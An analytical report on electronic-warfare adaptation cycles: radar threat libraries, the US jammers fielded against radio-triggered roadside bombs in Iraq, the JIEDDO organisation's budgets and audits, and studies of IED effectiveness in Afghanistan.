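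The coalition also had time that Israel did not have in 1973. More than five months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the start of the air campaign in January 1991, during which coalition air forces could record Iraqi signals and revise their libraries.

### War reserve modes and when to use them

Enemies create some gaps in a library deliberately, by holding some radar modes back for wartime. A war reserve mode may use a frequency range or pulse pattern that foreign analysts have never been able to record, so receivers fail to identify the radar or mistake it for something else. The SA-20 that the F-35s failed to identify in 2022 may have been using such a mode.

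A new signal gives an advantage only until the enemy records it and updates its libraries, so its owner has to choose carefully when to use it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats this as a general problem that also covers double agents, broken codes and new weapons. Using a means of surprise usually risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether the present occasion is important enough or to save the secret for a bigger one. Using a model of a rational decision-maker, Axelrod concludes that it should be saved for high stakes.

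A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why. Suppose that a secret radar mode works once. Each year brings either a war, with a probability of 10 percent, or a minor clash. Surprise is worth 50 units in a war and 1 unit in a clash. Let s be the chance that an unused secret survives until the next year, and V the value, at the start of a year, of keeping the mode for war. Then

V = 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × s × V, so V = 5 / (1 − 0.9s).

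If s is 90 percent, V is about 26. In a year with only a minor clash, the owner can use the mode and gain 1 unit, or wait and expect about 24 (s × V). Waiting is better unless s is below about 17 percent. An owner who expects spies or defectors to expose the mode within months should use it sooner.

This leaves out some of the drawbacks of waiting. Crews get little realistic practice with a mode they are not allowed to transmit, and it may fail when they need it. Forces may also suffer serious losses while they wait. Britain lost bombers on raid after raid in 1942 and 1943 while it held back its radar-reflecting foil.

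Axelrod also concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, because the opponent has a reason to behave predictably until then. He adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise, since it can make the observer more confident and gives the opponent more channels for deception. Israel's experience in 1973 fits both conclusions. Bolia writes that listening posts all along the Suez front intercepted large amounts of Egyptian radio traffic. Some of it was deliberately misleading, including instructions about leave and permission for officers to go on pilgrimage, and Israeli intelligence generally took it at face value.

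A threat library's success in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of its coverage in wartime. Suppose a receiver correctly identifies 99 percent of the signals it meets on patrol along a border. That figure covers only the modes the other side was willing to transmit while foreign aircraft were listening. If the other side has kept its best modes for war, the library will look complete until the first day of fighting. Several of those modes may then appear at once, and every aircraft with that library will have the same gaps.

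Analysts can sometimes find a reserved mode before the enemy uses it. The manual lists the study of foreign equipment among its main intelligence sources, and a captured or purchased radar may show which frequencies its hardware can produce. This works less well for radars that generate their signals in software. Vedula and colleagues warn that such radars can produce new signals and switch rapidly between them, so analysts can't tell from the hardware which of the possible signals the operators will choose.

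The Air Force also practises responding to changed signals, in exercises called Serene Byte. These can reveal a slow network or an untrained ground crew, but they cannot show which modes an enemy is holding back, because someone has to make up the changed signal beforehand.

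## Jammers and bomb triggers in Iraq, 2003 to 2008

Radars change slowly enough for a threat library to be useful, but the bomb makers in Iraq used consumer electronics. Paul Plemmons of the jammer manufacturer Sierra Nevada told Microwave Journal (2008) that if a jammer stopped one kind of radio trigger, a bomb maker could "just go to his closet and pull out another trigger mechanism". The trade magazine's history of the jammers relies heavily on the companies that sold them.

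Improvised explosive devices (IEDs) are homemade bombs, often planted beside or under a road. A radio-controlled IED explodes when its receiver picks up a signal from somebody watching the road. A jammer on a passing vehicle drowns out that signal but does not destroy the bomb, which may still go off once the vehicle is out of range.

### A system built against artillery

American troops entered Afghanistan in 2001 with only a few short-range jammers, according to *Calming the IED Storm*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of a history by Noah Shachtman in Wired. By late 2002 the Navy had developed a better jammer, the Acorn, which covered a set of frequencies with competing signals, but bombers soon learned to switch frequencies.

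Plemmons dated the start of the serious threat in Iraq to August 2003. The Army had not planned for it. Late that year, the Army began ordering large numbers of a jammer called Warlock, mainly because the manufacturer could adapt it quickly from an existing product, Shortstop. Shortstop protected troops from artillery shells with proximity fuzes, which send out a radio signal and set off the shell when the echo shows that the ground is near. It triggered the fuzes too early, while the shells were still high enough to be fairly harmless.

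Warlock had a simpler effect, which an Army official quoted in the military.com post *more on warlocks tricks* (2004) compared to a mobile phone call that never connects. The Wilson Quarterly says instead that the Warlock Green model set bombs off prematurely. The official's description is probably more reliable, since it dates from the time and the post explicitly contrasts Warlock with Shortstop on this point.

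The Green and Red models covered different frequency bands, so a vehicle that carried only one was still vulnerable to triggers in the other's band. The early sets also filled a Humvee's passenger seat, and the driver had to work the jammer while driving. The Army and Navy sent other stopgaps, including one developed at the Army's White Sands Missile Range.

For more than a year there were far too few jammers. In December 2004 the Army added $42 million to its $4.7 million Warlock budget, and in March 2005 General Richard Cody, its vice chief of staff, said it was buying more than 8,000 jammers. Cody called them "no silver bullet" but said they had contributed to a 40 percent drop in IED casualties, according to another military.com post, *army snaps up jammers* (2005). Purchasing rules contributed to the shortage. A third post, *buying regs gumming up ied fight* (2005), discussed a Wall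 Street Journal complaint about slow procurement, using the example of a contract for 845 jammers of another Warlock model that the Army had signed the previous summer.

### Bomb makers change radios

Bombers used mobile phones, satellite phones, long-range cordless phones and garage-door openers as triggers. Each bomb maker had favourites, so a convoy crossing several groups' territory might meet several kinds of trigger in one trip. A jammer built for one device was little use against others. John Russell, Sierra Nevada's chief engineer, pointed out that a vehicle could not carry 14 different pieces of equipment.

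Bomb makers benefited from the research of companies that sold phones and gadgets. A spokesman for the Navy command that managed the jammer programme said that its main goal was to stay ahead of the civilian telecommunications industry. Trigger signals were also hard to distinguish from the harmless transmissions of other devices, as the U.S. Army's *Rethinking IED Strategies* explains. Analysts can list a missile radar in a threat library because few other things transmit the same pattern of pulses, but a call that sets off a bomb looks much like any other phone call.

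Bombers also found out sooner than soldiers whether their equipment worked. *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Wilson, 2007), a report for the US Congress, describes a typical cell as having six to eight members, including a triggerman, a spotter and often a cameraman. The cameraman's videos were propaganda, but they must also have been a useful record of what went wrong. If a convoy drove past unharmed, the triggerman knew at once that something had failed, even if he could not tell whether the cause was a jammer or a bad connection, whereas the soldiers might not know that there had been a bomb. In 2008 manufacturers still hoped to add a function to some jammers that would tell the crew when the jammer had detected or defeated an IED.

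An unnamed defence executive told Shachtman that whenever American forces fielded a countermeasure, especially Warlock, the bombers "were able to outstrip it". By early 2006 the stopgaps were clearly not good enough, and the Pentagon began to spend heavily on replacements. The best known was Duke, which could detect trigger signals and jam them much more precisely than its predecessors. It had to be quick, because a Humvee at 50 miles an hour covers about 22 metres every second. The Pentagon called the family of jammers CREW, short for counter radio-controlled IED electronic warfare.

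Demand for jammers grew so fast that in October 2005 the deputy secretary of defence asked the Pentagon's rapid-purchasing office to help manage it, according to official testimony by Beasley (2008). The Navy took over in 2007. From 2006, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) led the Pentagon's work against IEDs. Wilson reports that it funded almost 14,000 jammers in about a year to August 2007. According to Defense Update's *US Outlines its Counter-IED Strategy*, JIEDDO bought 35,157 jammers of the newer generation.

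StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2008) reports that by October 2008 the current model, CREW 2.1, was reprogrammable and cost about $77,000. Defense Industry Daily describes a contract worth more than $1.7 billion for up to 25,000 of them, or about $68,000 each. At those prices, all 35,157 jammers would have cost roughly $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion. To adapt, the bombers had to buy another phone or garage-door opener.

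Reprogramming a jammer could counter some new triggers, but not those outside the range of its hardware. In September 2011 the manufacturer won a $103 million contract for 3,351 kits to upgrade one band of jammers already in service, or about $31,000 per kit, including spares and engineering support.

Work on the next generation of jammers began while the current one was still arriving. At the end of 2007 the Navy awarded four development contracts worth $37.5 million in total. A manager at BAE Systems, which also made jammers, called the resulting models "technology gapfillers" until a more ambitious system was ready. Nobody knew whether the tens of thousands of older jammers would work alongside that system.

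### Heat triggers and the decoy

A jammer has no effect on a bomb that uses no radio. Bombers could trigger a bomb through a wire, by the weight of a vehicle, or with a passive infrared sensor, which reacts to the heat of a passing vehicle. The infrared sensor transmits nothing that a receiver could detect and uses no radio signal that a jammer could block. No new setting or data file would have made the existing jammers work against it, so the Americans needed new hardware.

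Infrared triggers had appeared in southern Iraq by 2005. Bombers often combined them with explosively formed projectiles, bombs that fire a piece of metal fast enough to pierce heavy armour. American officials suspected Iran of supplying both, and investigators reportedly traced serial numbers on infrared triggers to bulk orders by Iran. Iran denied involvement. According to Wilson, most IED attacks on American forces came from Sunni insurgents, not from the Shia groups closest to Iran.

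The Americans responded with the Rhino, a decoy that JIEDDO developed in 2006. It was a heat source mounted in front of the vehicle, which triggered the sensor so that the bomb went off before the vehicle arrived. Delays in production and delivery left troops short of such equipment, and some soldiers improvised their own.

The Rhino was easy to see, and at first it always sat about the same distance ahead of the vehicle. Insurgents adjusted their bombs so that one set off by the decoy would hit the vehicle behind it. The Americans then made the distance adjustable, so bomb makers had to guess it. The decoy never protected vehicles against bombs set off by wires or pressure triggers.

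The Rhino resembles the longer foil that the RAF dropped in 1944. Both were simple to make once someone understood the enemy's sensor. But the Germans had to redesign and produce a radar to counter the foil, while the insurgents only had to watch the road and change how they set up a bomb. Making the decoy's distance from the vehicle adjustable was also easy, and a designer who expected insurgents to study the decoy might have done so from the start.

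### Jamming the wrong radios

The early jammers often blocked the troops' own radios, so some units left the jammers off. Other units doubted that they worked. Jim Periard of Syracuse Research, which made the Duke jammer, recalled that soldiers were at one time unwilling to use any jammer. One unit parked two vehicles side by side and used their antenna masts as football goalposts. The number of jammers delivered to Iraq therefore overstates how many convoys were protected.

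As in Northern Ireland, jamming more of the bombers' frequencies usually meant jamming more of the army's own. In Iraq nobody managed most of the radio spectrum. Wilson reports that jammers sometimes locked onto other American equipment, and The Wilson Quarterly notes that some jammed each other. Jamming could also endanger bomb disposal teams. In an Aviation Week report reproduced by Wave Farm, a radio arts organisation, an official named Buchanan said the Americans coordinated jamming when they knew people were near a bomb, to avoid setting it off by accident.

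Interference also affected drones. Buchanan said that a Predator based at Balad, north of Baghdad, risked losing its control link 35 miles from base, compared with 120 miles in the less crowded airwaves of Afghanistan. That cut the area it could safely cover by more than 90 percent. Ordinary radios and data links caused some of this loss, so it is unclear how much came from jammers. But the Americans also used drones to look for people planting bombs, so protecting convoys from one kind of attack may have made others harder to prevent.

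In 2006 General Peter Chiarelli gave the job of sorting this out to Frederick Harper, an officer who did not know what electronic warfare meant. Harper recalled in a U.S. Army article that Chiarelli pointed to a stack of blue folders holding condolence letters for the families of people killed by IEDs, and told him to make the folders go away. Harper had 11 sergeants to help him manage some 30,000 pieces of equipment.

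The Army had let its own electronic warfare skills lapse because its recent enemies had not seemed to require them. The Navy still had specialists, so Harper and a Navy captain, David Harrison, proposed bringing in about 300 and placing them at every level down to the battalion. Within a few months 295 had arrived, cutting the load to about 100 pieces of equipment each. They taught soldiers how to assign frequencies so that jammers and radios could work in the same place at the same time. In March 2007 General William Wallace, who ran the Army's training command, said he had heard no complaints about jammers on his latest trip to the region. Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications* (2007) quotes him as saying that the Navy's help had solved the problem "for the present".

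Building the Army's own expertise took much longer. According to Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up*, the Army created a specialist job for managing radio frequencies, with an 11-week course that covered jammers. It also began work on a planning tool that would show who was using which frequency on the battlefield. AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes soldiers learning the work in posts they shared with the other services. The Army approved a career field in electronic warfare only in early 2009 and expected to complete it in 2013, ten years after radio-controlled bombs became a serious threat in Iraq.

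Some commanders were already losing interest. Sergeant First Class Zachary Moon, who had worked with Harper, said that one of his bosses told him to stop spending time on electronic warfare because the unit had not bothered with it on its last deployment. Moon blamed this attitude on the jammers' success. Robert Belli, the Wild Weasel pilot whom the North Vietnamese shot down in 1971 after American crews had relaxed, made much the same complaint.

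### How quickly each side moved

Most of the dates are good enough only for rough estimates of update time.

| Change | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled bombs become a serious threat in Iraq, August 2003 | First jammers for this threat reach troops, 2004 | 5 months or more |
| The same | Army announces purchase of more than 8,000 jammers, March 2005 | 19 months, before delivery |
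| American forces field a new jammer | Bombers change their radios or triggers | Weeks to a few months |
| Infrared triggers appear, by 2005 | JIEDDO develops the Rhino, 2006 | A few months to two years |
| Jammers block the troops' own radios, by 2005 | General Wallace calls the problem solved, March 2007 | More than a year |

There is little evidence of how quickly the bombers adapted. A source in the jammer business told Microwave Journal that the insurgents could change methods in weeks, while American forces took months. Wilson cites Pentagon officials who said that protective equipment sometimes seemed less effective after a few months in the field, which suggests the bombers took a little longer. In its annual report for 2008, JIEDDO was proud to deliver equipment in months when the normal purchasing system took years. That was an achievement by the Pentagon's standards, but it was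 still slower than the insurgents.

In the simple model of alternating moves, if American forces took four months to update their jammers, troops would be protected 20 percent of the time if bomb makers needed one month to respond, and 50 percent of the time if they needed four. These figures probably understate the protection in Iraq, because bomb makers worked in many separate cells and some still used older triggers, which a jammer continued to block as long as soldiers kept it switched on.

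### Did the jammers fail?

In January 2007, military experts, including officers who had served in Iraq, said that the Pentagon had not managed to counter roadside bombs effectively (Salon, 2007). They had good evidence. American forces had been buying jammers for three years, but the bombers had found ways round each model, and explosively formed projectiles were becoming more common.

Jammers arguably help even when they only push bombers to give up radio, because the other triggers have drawbacks. A wire still lets the bomber choose which vehicle to attack, but somebody has to lay it without being noticed, and soldiers who spot it can follow it to the person at the other end. Plemmons estimated that troops found 70 to 80 percent of all IEDs by eye, so any extra trace on the ground mattered. With a pressure trigger the bomber can stay away, but he can't pick his target, and the bomb may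 kill a local family instead of soldiers.

By 2008 Russell was saying that jamming had driven bombers away from radio control, so the industry should concentrate on detecting bombs. He had an interest in praising jammers, but less of one in admitting that they were no longer enough. Moon's figures also suggest that bombers used radio control less. He estimated the number of radio-controlled IEDs found or set off at 1,700 to 2,200 a month early in his deployment, falling to an average of 750 a month after the Navy specialists had trained the troops.

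Moon goes too far in giving the training all the credit. The training might have lowered this count because more bombs failed to explode and nobody found them, or because bombers stopped making radio-controlled ones. In the second case, bombers would have switched to wires, pressure triggers or heat sensors for some of their bombs, and a count of radio-controlled bombs could not show how many. American deaths from roadside bombs also fell sharply by mid-2008, but by then the Pentagon had sent thousands of better-armoured trucks and was getting more help from Iraqis.

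Whether forcing bombers to abandon radio triggers saved lives depends on how dangerous the replacements were. Heat triggers make it harder to argue that it did. An armour-piercing bomb with a heat sensor needed no wire or radio signal, and it was deadlier than most of the bombs that jammers had stopped. Jamming did not create this weapon, because the type of trigger does not determine how well a bomb pierces armour, but it gave bombers a good reason to want a trigger that jammers could not defeat.

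Better evidence would be a count, for each kind of trigger, of the bombs insurgents planted, the ones troops found and the ones that hurt someone. The Pentagon restricted such information so that bombers would not learn which designs worked. Wilson reports that companies complained the restrictions also kept them from designing better countermeasures, and that JIEDDO was taking steps to give cleared people more access. The Pentagon inspector general's 2010 report on the jammers, *Counter Radio-Controlled Improvised Explosive Device Electronic Warfare (CREW) Program (Classified)*, remains secret apart from its title. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reports that congressional investigators concluded that year that it was impossible to show which of JIEDDO's programmes worked. StrategyPage estimated that insurgents in Iraq planted nearly 40 bombs for every American they killed,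 but that ratio doesn't separate jammed bombs from duds, bombs that troops found and bombs that failed to penetrate armour.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that the jammers made radio a much less attractive trigger in Iraq, even though most models gave troops only a few months' lead. The evidence does not support any particular estimate of lives saved. The advantage also did not carry over well to Afghanistan, where The Wilson Quarterly describes bombers using wood and fertiliser to make bombs that exploded when someone stepped on or drove over them. These bombs had no radio link to jam, and American forces there relied more on surveillance and intelligence.

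## The Pentagon's organisation against roadside bombs

JIEDDO, which paid for tens of thousands of the jammers, grew out of a 12-member task force that the Army set up in 2003. In 2004 American commanders in the Middle East asked for something like the Manhattan Project. According to DefenceTalk, a task force covering all the services was set up in June 2005. JIEDDO followed in early 2006, and its director reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence.

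In September 2008 the organisation's director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, confirmed that it had a staff of about 3,600, at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats* (2009). Two months later the committee's inquiry report, *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), put the figure at 3,100. By either count most were contractors, and the permanent staff numbered 468.

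### Money that could move quickly

Carr (2011), a Marine engineer officer who had worked against IEDs in Iraq, points out in *Defeating the IED* that the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing system dated from the Cold War and was notoriously slow. Carr adds that the four services were running overlapping programmes.

Much of the delay came from the budget. Bradley Berkson, who ran the Pentagon's programme analysis office, said at the 2008 hearing that his main job was planning for 2010 to 2015. Bombers could adopt a new trigger the following month, and nobody could have budgeted for a counter to it two years earlier. William Beasley, whose office handled urgent purchases, said that officials often had the legal power to move faster, but that it was hard to get junior programme managers and contracting officers to use it.

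Congress therefore gave JIEDDO unusually flexible money. Congress normally votes separate sums for research, procurement and operations, and the Pentagon needs approval to move money between them. JIEDDO could move its money without prior approval and had three years to spend it. Its director could approve projects costing up to $25 million, and the deputy secretary decided on larger ones. Beasley's office had very little money of this kind in 2008 and had to ask the services to pay for urgent equipment unrelated to IEDs. Beasley said having money available would have saved months.

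The table shows what Congress provided for JIEDDO and its predecessors. The last two figures come from a second hearing, held in October 2009 and published by the House Armed Services Committee as *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats* (2010).

| Budget year | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.1 |
| 2005 | 1.3 |
| 2006 | 3.6 |
| 2007 | 4.4 |
| 2008 | 4.3 |
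| 2009 | 3.1 |
| 2010 | 2.1 |

Metz attributed the fall to JIEDDO having already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Jammers alone had cost close to $1 billion in some years, and intelligence work against the bombers cost less. The table leaves out most of the spending on armour. DefenceTalk puts the bill for mine-resistant trucks, which JIEDDO did not fund, at $40 billion.

Nearly all of JIEDDO's money came from emergency war spending, which bypassed the committees that normally authorise defence programmes. This helped JIEDDO act quickly, but it also meant Congress examined the spending less closely.

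### From request to delivery

Metz told Congress that JIEDDO delivered equipment in 30 days to 24 months, depending on the technology. In a later written answer, he gave the normal range as four to 24 months. JIEDDO's target was to find and develop a countermeasure within four to 12 months, and to field and assess it within 12 to 24. Like the Air Force's 24-hour goal, these figures left out any time before someone noticed the new threat.

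JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) gives one of its clearest timelines for a training project. In early 2008 JIEDDO's task force in Afghanistan saw that bombers were turning to homemade explosives and that American troops needed to learn to recognise them. In May JIEDDO approved $270,000 to deal with this. By June a team that included military specialists, coalition experts and a representative of the federal agency for firearms and explosives had begun visiting the main training centres to teach their staff. By the end of September the centres had 14 mock bomb-making laboratories, and more than 150 instructors had taught the subject to units preparing to deploy.

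The first lessons therefore came within about six months of the discovery. If the project had waited for the regular budget, it could hardly have received money before October 2009, when the 2010 budget year began. But this comparison slightly overstates JIEDDO's advantage, because a service could probably have found $270,000 in its existing training budget, and a course, unlike equipment, doesn't have to be manufactured. The lessons also went to units that had not yet left for the war, so troops already in Afghanistan gained little from them.

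Equipment usually took longer to reach troops in large numbers. The first Rhino heat decoys, improvised in the field, appeared in Iraq in May 2006. By September 2008, more than 16,000 of an improved version were there. By then JIEDDO had also paid for 700 small robots that let convoys inspect suspicious objects from a distance, and 322 had arrived.

Some projects failed. In 2008 JIEDDO cancelled a high-powered radio transmitter, a remote-control kit for Humvees and a device meant to disable bombs with an electrical discharge. The House committee accepted such failures as a consequence of moving fast, and advised the Pentagon to take more risks when casualties were high and fewer otherwise. Carr recalls stranger proposals from his time in the field, including attempts to train bees to find bombs.

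### Devices, networks and training

JIEDDO divided its work into three parts. One of them, "defeat the device", received 56 percent of its money in 2007 and 2008 and covered jammers, robots, armour and detectors. It also paid for simpler things, such as more than 1,600 barriers to stop bombers from hiding explosives in the drainage pipes under roads. Carr argues that the simpler equipment, such as better armour and rollers that set off mines, did the most good, because bomb makers could outpace the development of more advanced equipment.

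Because jammers left the bomber free to try again, the second part, "attack the network", targeted the people who financed, supplied, built and planted the bombs. It took 30 percent. JIEDDO ran an intelligence centre that searched more than 100 databases to answer questions from units in the field. Requests rose from 84 a month in 2007 to almost 170 in 2008. JIEDDO also placed experienced police investigators with combat brigades. In one case, investigators traced electronic parts to an Iraqi firm called Sea Sun, which JIEDDO described as a front for al-Qaeda. After troops detained several of its members, bombs with those parts became much less common.

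"Train the force" took 12 percent. Its headquarters was at Fort Irwin in California. It paid for practice roads lined with mock bombs at bases across the United States, and supplied imitation Iraqi houses with furniture and documents for soldiers to search.

#### What happened to a recovered bomb

Recovered bombs helped with all three parts of this work. Specialist teams of bomb technicians, intelligence analysts and investigators photographed the site, collected the components, looked for fingerprints and compared the results with earlier cases. A fingerprint could identify a suspect, and similar wiring could link several bombs to one maker. From a new kind of trigger, engineers learned what they had to defeat and instructors learned what to teach. The FBI ran a central laboratory in the United States, which JIEDDO helped to fund, and could tell whether devices were moving between countries.

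The House committee uses a story, which it labels a dramatisation, to illustrate how a roadside bomb can lead to a raid. A bomb explodes as a clearance team removes it from the road, injuring nobody. Specialists arrive within 20 minutes and find a fingerprint that matches a suspect in a nearby village. A drone watches the suspect's house for several days and records people unloading packages. Troops then arrest him. The story shows how JIEDDO wanted the process to work, but it is not evidence of how often or how quickly it worked that way.

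Investigators needed time and a steady supply of evidence. A patrol that saw someone planting a bomb could kill him at once or follow him to try to find the bomb maker. Metz left that choice to commanders in the field. In Iraq, troops had found and cleared about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 bombs that insurgents planted each month at the peak, which gave analysts plenty of evidence. In Afghanistan, troops also found about half, but by late 2009 they had collected much less material because insurgents there had only recently begun using bombs heavily.

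JIEDDO also tried to predict what the bombers would do next. In 2008 it set up a group to examine each new project from the enemy's point of view, including what technology bombers could buy to defeat it, so that work on the next countermeasure could begin early.

### Measuring success

JIEDDO's official mission was to defeat IEDs "as weapons of strategic influence". Nobody expected the bombs to disappear, so JIEDDO's leaders took the mission to mean stopping them from swaying American public opinion and political decisions. At the 2008 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Vic Snyder, asked Metz how he would know when he had succeeded. Metz said he had set no numerical target and that setting one would be dangerous, because a few attacks could determine whether it was met. Snyder agreed. Carr considers the mission impossible and compares it to ordering an office in Washington to make insurgents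 stop using Kalashnikov rifles.

JIEDDO's preferred statistic was the number of bombs per coalition casualty. In June 2003 each bomb caused more than one casualty on average, and by 2008 insurgents had to plant more than nine bombs to cause one. The House committee objected that armour and tips from Iraqis had also affected this ratio, and that it could improve while casualties rose. For example, if 100 bombs cause 100 casualties one month and 1,800 bombs cause 200 in a later month, the ratio improves ninefold even though casualties double.

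Metz conceded in writing that better armour, new trucks and the troops themselves deserved part of the credit. He listed other metrics that JIEDDO had begun to use, such as casualties per 1,000 troops, and offered to supply the classified figures in private. JIEDDO had also started to compare changes in the bombers' triggers with the arrival dates of new equipment. This was more promising because it could show whether a particular piece of equipment had made bombers change their methods.

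Counting activity was easier, but it could mislead. JIEDDO's annual report counted 182,000 visits to its intelligence website in 2008, up from 1,604 the year before. Congressional staff who went to the intelligence centre learned that most of the website visits came from JIEDDO's own people, who were looking for material to answer requests.

### What the auditors found

JIEDDO was supposed to lead all the Pentagon's work against IEDs, but the House committee found that JIEDDO did not seem to know about all of that work. A separate military study had counted 185 efforts across the Pentagon to attack hostile networks, with nobody coordinating them. Some targeted other enemies, but the commands that fought terrorists and drug traffickers complained that JIEDDO was repeating their work.

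The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, raised similar problems at the October 2009 hearing. Snyder put several of its criticisms to Metz one by one.

| GAO's criticism | Metz's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody had a complete database of projects against IEDs | He agreed and said that JIEDDO was working on one, but thought some overlap was useful for covering gaps |
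| Many projects bypassed the normal review | He had approved some projects under $25 million quickly because troops needed them, and the services heard about them in other meetings |
| The services struggled to take over JIEDDO's projects | Some friction was natural because JIEDDO moved faster than the services' budgets, and it was easing |
| JIEDDO developed jammers without fully considering what the services needed | Bombers kept changing frequencies, and a senior Pentagon council had since settled who was responsible for what |

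The second criticism was the most serious. Of the 56 projects GAO examined, 48 had skipped all or part of JIEDDO's review process. Sixteen of those required approval from the director or the deputy secretary. JIEDDO had set up the process in 2007, partly because companies complained that it was slow to evaluate their proposals. In July 2009, JIEDDO also reported a serious weakness in its internal controls that had existed since its founding.

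Urgency is a reasonable defence for approving a project quickly, but it doesn't explain why nobody kept a full list of projects. As Snyder pointed out, Metz needed such a list to know which overlaps were useful. In 2012, GAO was still reporting that the Pentagon had no process for producing one.

Duncan Hunter, a congressman who had been in Fallujah in 2004, thought JIEDDO should insist that aircraft watch the most dangerous roads in Afghanistan day and night to catch bombers as they dug. Metz replied that JIEDDO could supply the equipment and show commanders where the bombs were concentrated, but he would not direct their operations from Washington. Congress was holding JIEDDO responsible for a result that depended heavily on how others used its equipment.

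JIEDDO's planning did not improve much. In March 2007 GAO found that JIEDDO had no strategic plan. It wrote a 47-page strategy that July, but the deputy secretary did not sign it and asked for a shorter version. The House committee judged the shorter version too general to guide decisions about money and staff. In 2010, according to Inside Defense, GAO accepted that JIEDDO's overall effect was difficult to measure, but said JIEDDO had not consistently collected the data needed to measure it. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) found that JIEDDO had either departed from good planning practice or abandoned its attempts. Six years after JIEDDO's founding, GAO was still calling for goals based on results.

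These findings do not show that JIEDDO's equipment failed. Units in the field generally praised JIEDDO, especially for its speed and intelligence support. But without good data on results, JIEDDO could not tell which projects deserved more money, and a fast purchasing system could also deliver useless devices quickly.

### A smaller organisation with a wider mission

The Pentagon decided in May 2008 to keep JIEDDO permanently, which raised the question of what else JIEDDO should do. The mission statement of its intelligence centre already mentioned "other focused asymmetric threats", meaning other ways for a weaker enemy to attack a stronger one. Metz attributed JIEDDO's success to its narrow focus and feared that it would lose that focus if it took on too much too quickly. Special Operations Command suggested that JIEDDO might no longer be needed and that existing organisations could take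 over its work.

JIEDDO shrank as the American role in Afghanistan did. Lopez (2014), in *Counter-IED Organization to Continue at Smaller Size*, reported a plan to cut the staff from about 3,000 to 1,000 by the end of that budget year, and perhaps later to 400. The director, Lieutenant General John Johnson, wanted to keep the intelligence work and the staff who lived with combat units and reported their problems. He warned that some parts of JIEDDO could take a year or more to rebuild, and that troops would suffer in the meantime.

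In 2015 the Pentagon renamed JIEDDO the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency, a name that covered improvised threats other than bombs. In 2016 it moved the agency into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works mainly against weapons of mass destruction.

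## What the records of attacks and casualties show

American troops became better at finding roadside bombs. In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017), a Navy bomb disposal officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, estimates that troops found and cleared 40 percent of the bombs in the earliest months of the two wars and 60 percent by the end of 2011. Shell also reports that the number of attacks per casualty rose from five to 20 in Iraq but fell from 14 to 11 in Afghanistan through 2010, which means the average attack in Afghanistan became more dangerous. Over both wars the bombs killed more than 3,500 Americans, about 60 percent of the American dead in Iraq and half in Afghanistan.

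The number of people hurt depends on three quantities:

casualties = bombs planted × share that explode × casualties per explosion.

Finding more bombs lowers the second quantity, and armour lowers the third. Attacks per casualty combines the two and also depends on what people count as an attack. JIEDDO's figures for Iraq were lower than Shell's, probably because of different definitions or dates, so the two sets of figures match only in the direction of the change.

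When troops found more bombs, bombers could cheaply make up for it by planting more. If troops cut the share of bombs that explode from 60 in 100 to 40 in 100, bombers can get back to 60 explosions by planting 150 bombs instead of 100. Shell writes that a $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle. At $265 each, the 50 extra bombs cost $13,250. Bombs also got cheaper during the wars, while armour, jammers and mine detectors got more expensive.

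This ratio helps explain why the bombers could afford to carry on, but it does not show that the vehicle was a bad purchase. The price of a bomb leaves out the labour and danger of planting it, and a wrecked vehicle may still have saved its crew.

### Nine years of Afghan records

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) used much more detailed data, from declassified American military records of 94,679 events in Afghanistan between January 2006 and November 2014. These were 36,681 explosions, 43,420 planted bombs that troops cleared, and 14,578 discoveries of stored bombs or materials. About 46 percent of the planted bombs exploded, and explosions made up about 39 percent of all events.

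The study measured effectiveness in two ways. It recorded whether each bomb exploded or troops cleared it in time, and it graded each explosion as having no effect, damaging a vehicle, wounding somebody or killing somebody. About 48 percent of explosions wounded or killed someone. Neither measure depends on how many bombs the insurgents planted, so a bombing campaign could double in size without counting as more effective.

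Trebbi and colleagues looked for a trend in the share of bombs that exploded by comparing bombs from different dates, allowing for location and month. Month matters because a smaller share exploded in winter, when most full-time fighters left for Pakistan. Their main statistical model found no significant trend. A second model found a small but significant rise, from 37 percent of bombs exploding in 2006 to 40 percent in 2014. Both models estimate almost the same slope, about 0.4 percentage points a year, and differ mainly in the margin of error. The main model's margin is wider because it allows for similarities among bombs in the same area. Its most precise version still makes a fall of more than about three percentage points over the whole period unlikely.

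Overall, explosions became much more likely to cause casualties, mainly because a larger share of the bombs hit Afghan army units rather than coalition troops. An explosion caused a casualty about 30 percent of the time when it hit coalition troops, about 50 percent when it hit Afghan army units with coalition support, and about 75 percent when it hit Afghan army units without it. For example, if 80 of every 100 explosions hit coalition troops and the other 20 hit unsupported Afghan units, 39 of the 100 cause casualties. If the proportions are reversed, 66 do, even though the casualty rate for each group is unchanged.

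The estimated casualty rate for coalition troops alone went from 30 percent in 2006 to 32.5 percent in 2014, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The rate for Afghan forces as a whole rose. Trebbi and colleagues concluded that bombs were at least as likely to explode and cause harm at the end of the period as at the beginning. Meanwhile, the United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research and development against IEDs, and a further $50 billion in total on vehicles designed to resist them in Iraq and Afghanistan.

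#### How firm the result is

The published version, by Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2020), reaches the same conclusion. Its *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* repeats the analysis using average weekly rates for each district, and expands the data from 24,603 district-weeks to 28,162. It also controls for American spending on equipment for Afghan forces. Coalition casualty rates still show no significant trend.

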